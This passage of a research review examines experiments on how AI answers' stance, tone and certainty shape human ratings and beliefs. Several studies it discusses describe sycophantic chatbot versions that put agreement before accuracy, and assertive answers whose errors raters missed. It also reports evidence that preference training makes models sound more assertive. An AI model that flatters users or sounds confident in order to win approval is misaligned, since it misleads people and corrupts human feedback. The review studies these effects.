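Some of the rewrites published with RATE break the first assumption. One answer described potatoes, tomatoes and okra as "popular choices". The negative rewrite changed this to "unpopular choices", and the rewrite back to a positive tone changed it to "unique and exciting options". The negative version therefore makes a different factual claim, and comparing the two rewrites doesn't remove that claim's effect on the score.

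Certainty and intensity would probably cause the same trouble. If a language model makes an answer more emphatic whenever it makes it more certain, and calmer whenever it adds hedges, then the more certain rewrite will always be the more intense one.

We can work out the error with the rating equation, leaving out interactions. Let certainty raise ratings by bC = 0.4 and intensity lower them by bI = −0.3. Suppose also that the certain rewrite is more intense than the hedged one by 0.5, or half of the full change from calm to heated, as in the invented table of judges' scores. RATE then returns

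bC + 0.5 × bI = 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25

The true effect of certainty is 0.4, so the estimate is more than a third too low. If raters disliked intensity more, with bI = −0.8, RATE would return zero and the experimenter would conclude that certainty makes no difference.

Comparing the originals with the second rewrites can't detect this error, although it did expose unintended changes when Reber and colleagues reversed the sentiment of answers. The first rewrite makes a calm, hedged answer certain and more emphatic, and the second makes it calm and hedged again, so its score rises by 0.25 and then falls by the same amount.

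Checking the two directions separately doesn't help either. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model prefers one answer to another, then tested each reason by adding the feature it named to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Only 48% of the reasons proposed by the most successful version of the system passed in both directions. "Certainty raises the score" would pass in our example, since adding certainty raises the score by 0.25 and removing it lowers the score by the same amount.

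The judges' scores do reveal the problem, because they show that intensity moved along with certainty. They also offer a way to correct the estimate. In the table, the change from calm to heated raised judged certainty by 0.5, a fifth of the 2.5 that the deliberate change produced. A comparison of heated and calm answers would therefore return −0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.22. The experimenter now has two equations:

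bC + 0.5 × bI = 0.25

0.2 × bC + bI = −0.22

Solving them gives bC = 0.4 and bI = −0.3, the true values.

This correction assumes that ratings change in proportion to the judges' scores and that the judges can tell the dimensions apart. If the judges called the certain answers more emphatic only because certainty and emphasis usually go together, then the tone did not change, 0.25 was already right, and the correction introduces an error. It is safer to reword the texts until the judges see little difference in tone, and to use the equations only to correct for the difference that remains.

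## What rating experiments on AI answers have varied and found

Few experiments on AI answers could separate position, tone and certainty. Most have changed which side the answer takes, or given a language model a broad instruction such as "be assertive" without controlling what else changed in the answer. The experiments also measure different outcomes. Participants rate how good an answer is in one, say whether it contains errors in another, and report what they believe after reading it in a third. An answer can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

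### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked whether confident wording misleads the people who rate AI answers. They had five language models write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some texts, they gave the model a hidden instruction to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. For others, the hidden instruction was to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. The remaining texts had an instruction to use complex language, an instruction to use simple language, or no added instruction.

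One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Hosking and colleagues also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
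|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. If every error they marked was real, crowdworkers noticed more than half of the errors in cautious answers but only about one in eleven in assertive ones.

The researchers' percentages match 14 faulty answers out of 57 assertive ones and 6 out of 48 cautious ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The crowdworkers judged about 300 answers for each instruction, so there is stronger evidence that they marked fewer errors in assertive answers than that assertive answers contained more errors.

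Readers may have trusted the confident answers and checked them less, although the instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They may also have disliked the hesitant answers and marked errors that weren't there. An earlier part of the study makes this second explanation plausible. People also marked more factual errors in answers that a model had written for a different request, though these should have been irrelevant but no less true. The cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, so some of the 7.1% may be false alarms.

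The instructions also changed much more than confidence. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without an added instruction. Their cautious answers tended to be shorter and contained fewer facts that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe with 500 grams of sloes. It offered to explain regular gin instead when told to be cautious, and gave a different recipe with half a cup of sloes when told to be assertive. Someone may therefore have preferred the assertive answer to the cautious one because it gave the recipe requested, rather than because it sounded more confident.

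Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68 across the answers. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since a good answer may strike people as assertive. The wording of their question makes this more likely, because they asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" and people will often call an answer good if it persuades them. The correlation therefore does not show that adding "undoubtedly" would raise an answer's score.

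Position extremity hardly applies to a recipe or a news summary, but rhetorical intensity may have changed. A sentiment-analysis program scored the answers differently depending on the instructions they were written under, which suggests that their emotional tone changed along with their confidence.

The study also offered early evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. At the same level of quality, Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command, which was not. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the two models came from different companies and differed in size and training data.

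### Three levels of expressed certainty

Later experiments have found some advantages in hedging. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on an AI system's wrong answers. In 2025 Xu, Song and Lee found that answers that expressed uncertainty appropriately produced more trust and satisfaction than answers that sounded overconfident. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) cites both results and reports an experiment that tested three levels of certainty.

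In one experiment, 304 American participants each judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions from a Reddit forum. They gave their view of each statement on a slider before and after reading an AI answer. The answers varied in detail (low or high, measured by the number of facts, sources and statistics) and in certainty (low, medium or high). Low-certainty answers included hedges such as "I'm not sure", high-certainty answers included boosters such as "undoubtedly", and medium-certainty answers had neither.

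The medium level separates the effect of hedges from that of boosters. The researchers made the low and high versions from the medium one by telling a language model to add the phrases without changing the content. The table shows the results, with one figure corrected as explained below.

| Expressed certainty | Average movement towards the AI's stance | Perceived influence of the AI (0 to 100) | Trials in which people moved away from the AI's stance |
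|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.6 points | 56.7 | 22.7% |
| Medium | 15.6 points | 63.1 | 17.6% |
| High | 13.2 points | 61.9 | 17.5% |

Medium certainty moved people most, but the evidence that hedges reduced movement is stronger than the evidence that boosters did. For low-detail answers, Wu and colleagues estimated that medium certainty moved people 5.84 points more than low certainty, and high certainty 3.42 points more, each with a standard error of 1.16. They did not compare medium and high certainty directly, and the gap of about 2.1 standard errors only just passes the usual threshold for significance. Similarly, Macharla Vasu and colleagues' AI reviewers clearly penalized hedges but did not respond consistently to boosters.

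Wu and colleagues also found that people switched sides significantly more often with medium certainty than with low certainty, while high certainty did not significantly increase switching compared with low. They conclude that overconfidence may discourage people from changing sides. But one significant and one non-significant result do not show that medium and high certainty differ in their effects.

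Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Wu and colleagues report an average movement of 11.6 points for both low-detail and high-detail answers, but also say that detail made a significant difference. The averages for the three certainty levels imply an overall average of about 13.1, and so do the averages for the two kinds of statement. If the low-detail figure is right, the high-detail figure should be about 14.7.

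The text also states that people moved away from the AI's stance in 45.1% of high-certainty trials, but the table of counts lists 425 such cases among about 2,432 trials, or 17.5%. The text reports more such cases for medium certainty than for low certainty, but the table lists fewer (429 against 553). The coefficient given in the text for this comparison is identical to the one for switching sides, so it may be a copying error. None of these mistakes affects the average movement at each certainty level.

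The experiment gives a much better estimate of the effect of certainty than the 2023 study does, but its wording raises some doubts. "I am confident" describes the speaker's state of mind, while "undoubtedly" implies that nobody could reasonably disagree. Both counted as high certainty, so the results cannot show whether readers respond to them differently. The low-certainty phrase "I cannot provide a definitive answer" is close to a refusal. Wu and colleagues defined the three levels of certainty by the phrases in the text and did not ask readers how sure or how emphatic the answers seemed. They list emotional tone among the features they did not study.

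Hedging doesn't seem to have made the AI's stance harder to identify. Participants misread it in about 10% of trials, with 246 mistakes at low certainty, 218 at medium and 248 at high.

The main limitation for contested questions is that the statistical model estimates a single effect of certainty across facts and opinions. The AI was always right in the factual task and took the participant's side half the time in the opinion task. Readers may well welcome confidence about where the 2016 Olympics took place but resent it on a matter of opinion. The experiment also did not vary position extremity, since each answer supported or opposed a statement that someone else had written.

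### One slider for agreement and certainty

Wu and colleagues measured beliefs on a single scale from 0 to 100. For factual claims, the scale ran from "certainly false" to "certainly true", which suits a yes-or-no claim. For opinions, it ran from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". They treated distance from the middle as the strength of the belief in both cases, but for an opinion this distance can reflect how much someone agrees or disagrees, how sure they are, or both.

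Suppose people combine the two by the invented rule

slider = 50 + 50 × agreement × certainty

where agreement and certainty each run from 0 to 1. Two residents read a confident answer in favour of closing streets to cars.

| Resident | Agreement | Certainty | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident, before | 1.0 | 0.4 | 70 |
| Second resident, before | 0.5 | 0.8 | 70 |
| Either resident, after | 1.0 | 0.8 | 90 |

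Both residents move from 70 to 90, so an experimenter who sees only the slider would record the same change. The first resident has become surer of a view she already held completely, while the second agrees twice as much as before but is no surer.

This makes the high-certainty result hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues suggest that assertive language can strengthen or weaken a belief without reversing it. On the opinion questions, the boosters might have made readers more confident without changing their positions, or they might have shifted those positions slightly. Asking two separate questions, as Rathje and colleagues did about gun control, would help distinguish these possibilities.

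The slider also had no midpoint, because the researchers wanted everyone to take a side. Someone with no opinion had to choose 49 or 51. Moving from 49 to 51 counted as switching sides, while moving from 51 to 99 did not.

Ordinary rating scales can also fail to separate extremity from certainty. A rater who chooses "strongly agree" for "I approve of this AI response" may like the answer very much, or may like it moderately and be certain of that judgment. Experimenters usually treat the choice as a measure of how much the rater approves.

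### Answers for one side, the other side or both

Stray and colleagues varied the direction of AI answers on 20 American political issues, such as abortion and gun control. They scored agreement with "I approve of this AI response" from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). The table shows the average scores for answers GPT 5.4 wrote for one side or for both.

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
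|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

People in the study rated a balanced answer only 0.06 lower than one that took their own side, a drop of about 8%. The drop was larger on some issues, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving money from the police to social services.

GPT 5.4 wrote both kinds of one-sided answer from the same instructions with only the side changed, so we can attribute the difference between them, 0.27 for each group, mostly to direction. The arguments necessarily differed too, and one side's could have been better, but that would not explain why each group preferred its own side.

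The 0.06 difference is harder to attribute, because the balanced answers also had a different format. They began by acknowledging more than one view, gave each side a short paragraph of equal length, and ended with the trade-offs. The instructions for one-sided answers were to use a declarative tone and state arguments "directly as facts", without attributing them to supporters. The one-sided answers may therefore have expressed more certainty. If readers disliked that, presenting both sides lowers ratings by more than 0.06, and if they liked it, by less.

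The study did not vary position extremity. The minimum wage question, for example, was about 15 dollars an hour, and no answer argued for 12 or 20. Participants also chose between only two positions on each issue. For abortion, one option was "illegal in all/most cases", so people who wanted no exceptions and people who wanted several chose the same option. The data cannot show whether readers approve less of an answer on their own side when it is further from their exact position.

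Each participant also rated whether the answer was fair, was biased against their view, included their view and summarised the issue well. These ratings correlated strongly with approval, and Stray and colleagues argue that they all measure a single underlying reaction. If so, researchers can't tell from ratings of fairness or bias whether a rater objected to the answer's position, tone or confidence.

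Correlated ratings can still respond differently to a change in the answer. Agreement that the answer was fair was no more than 2% lower for balanced answers than for one-sided answers that readers agreed with, a much smaller drop than in approval. Researchers would therefore find that balance lowers ratings slightly if they ask about approval, but hardly at all if they ask about fairness.

Participants' comments give some hints about tone and certainty. A language model sorted the comments of people who gave an answer very low scores, and the table shows how common three of the complaints were.

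| Complaint | Among people who disliked a one-sided answer | Among people who disliked a balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Presents only one side | 60% | 45% |
| States debatable claims too confidently | 16% | 16% |
| Uses an inappropriate tone | 13% | 19% |

People who disliked one-sided answers and people who disliked balanced ones complained about overconfidence equally often, but people disliked 14% of one-sided answers and only 4% of balanced ones. About 2.2% of all ratings of one-sided answers therefore included this complaint, compared with about 0.6% for balanced answers. The declarative style may have annoyed readers, but people who dislike an answer's politics may also find fault with its manner, and 45% of those who disliked a balanced answer called it one-sided.

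The users' questions, which came from Reddit, did vary in rhetorical intensity, from neutral to highly charged. Participants approved less of answers to charged questions. However, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the questions' tone, because the charged questions were not rewrites of the neutral ones and often raised different points.

### Chatbots that take a side in conversation

Several experiments published in 2026 had people talk to a chatbot that agreed or disagreed with them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans choose an issue and write down their view. A GPT-4.1 chatbot then presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The factorial design varied agreement separately from party.

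The main outcome was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. It averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. The table shows how each group's result differed from that of people who talked with an agreeing chatbot from their own party.

| Chatbot's party | Chatbot agrees | Chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own party | 0 (reference) | −3.12 |
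| The other party | −5.29 | −3.02 |

Party and agreement usually go together in real conversations, so Kim and colleagues used a chatbot to separate them. Compared with agreement, disagreement lowered polarization by 3.12 points when the chatbot belonged to the participant's own party and raised it by 2.27 points when the chatbot belonged to the other party. The average effect was −0.43 points, so an experimenter who ignored party would have concluded that disagreement had little effect on polarization.

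The result for the disagreeing chatbot from the other party is doubtful, because it disappeared when the researchers kept only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. They suggest that it may partly reflect an instruction to keep the conversation civil. A respectful tone may have made the disagreement harder to notice, so that some participants reacted as if the chatbot agreed with them. If so, rhetorical intensity affected which side these participants thought the chatbot was on.

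Participants answered the check after the experimenters had assigned them to a chatbot, and those who identified the stance correctly may have been more attentive or more political than those who didn't. Dropping the others means the groups are no longer fully random.

The experiment measured feelings about parties more than reactions to the answers. Participants were less satisfied with the conversations that defied their expectations, even though those conversations reduced polarization. Their own positions did not change measurably, and most of the effects had faded a month later.

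*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots that opposed the user's arguments, supported them or stayed balanced. Each of the 83 participants talked to one chatbot and then discussed the same topic with another person. Those who talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more but trusted the chatbot less. Those who talked to the supportive one used more agreeable language in the later discussion.

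The difference between opinion change and trust resembles the difference between belief change and acceptance in the discrepancy research. A developer who selected chatbots by trust would discard the one that changed the most minds. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, though, because there were fewer than 30 people per chatbot on average. The three chatbots also differed in more than the side they took, because a chatbot that objects to every argument will supply different facts from one that agrees.

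Song and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tanprasert and colleagues that varied a debating chatbot's rhetorical style. Persuasive rhetoric led people to reflect more deeply, while quarrelsome rhetoric led them to strengthen their own counterarguments. This experiment comes closer to testing rhetorical intensity, although a quarrelsome speaker may also seem more certain.

### Agreement, validation and directness in one prompt

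Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini in conversations about policies such as a ban on single-use plastics. The "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. A mildly sycophantic version was supportive and criticized gently, and a strongly sycophantic one put agreement before accuracy. The fourth version had no special instructions.

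The 200 participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the version without special instructions. The prompts changed agreement, praise and directness together, so participants may have minded being contradicted, missed the compliments or disliked the blunt manner. A gently worded version that disagreed just as often would help distinguish these explanations. In a separate test, the objective version kept to the truth 81.9% of the time under pressure from a simulated user, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions.

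Naveed and Fain asked about opinion and confidence separately, before and after each conversation. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between the four versions. But people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the version without special instructions. A single slider for opinion and confidence together could have recorded that loss of confidence as movement towards the other side.

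The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed modest differences in opinion change. It also found no significant difference in ratings between the sycophantic versions and the one without special instructions. That version already agreed with users 71.7% of the time on one of the researchers' tests, which may have left little room for more agreement to improve ratings.

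### What each experiment can attribute

No published experiment on AI answers appears to vary position extremity, rhetorical intensity and epistemic certainty in combination. The table compares the six main experiments in this section.

| Study | Varied on purpose | Held fixed or left free | What people reported | What the study can attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Assertiveness, as a mixture of certainty, persuasive tone and apparent expertise; complexity | Content, length and refusals were free to change | Quality, errors, and a combined rating of assertiveness and persuasiveness | Differences between whole instructions, not an effect of certainty |
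| Wu and colleagues | Three levels of expressed certainty, two levels of detail | Same statement in every version; intensity not measured | Belief on one slider, perceived influence | An effect of adding hedges, and less clearly of boosters, averaged over facts and opinions |
| Stray and colleagues | Direction, and one-sided or balanced format | One policy per issue; certainty may have changed with format | Approval, fairness, bias and related ratings | An effect of taking the reader's side or the opposite one; the effect of balance includes format and possibly certainty |
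| Kim and colleagues | Agreement with the user, chatbot's party | Instruction to stay civil; extremity and certainty not varied | Warmth towards parties, perceived distance, satisfaction | Effects of agreement that depend on party, with doubt about one of the four groups |
| Song and colleagues | Opposing, supportive or balanced stance | Extremity, intensity and certainty not varied separately | Opinion change, trust | Differences between whole chatbots |
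| Naveed and Fain | Agreement, validation and directness together | Extremity, intensity and certainty not varied separately | Respect, trust and satisfaction; opinion and confidence separately | Differences between whole sets of instructions |
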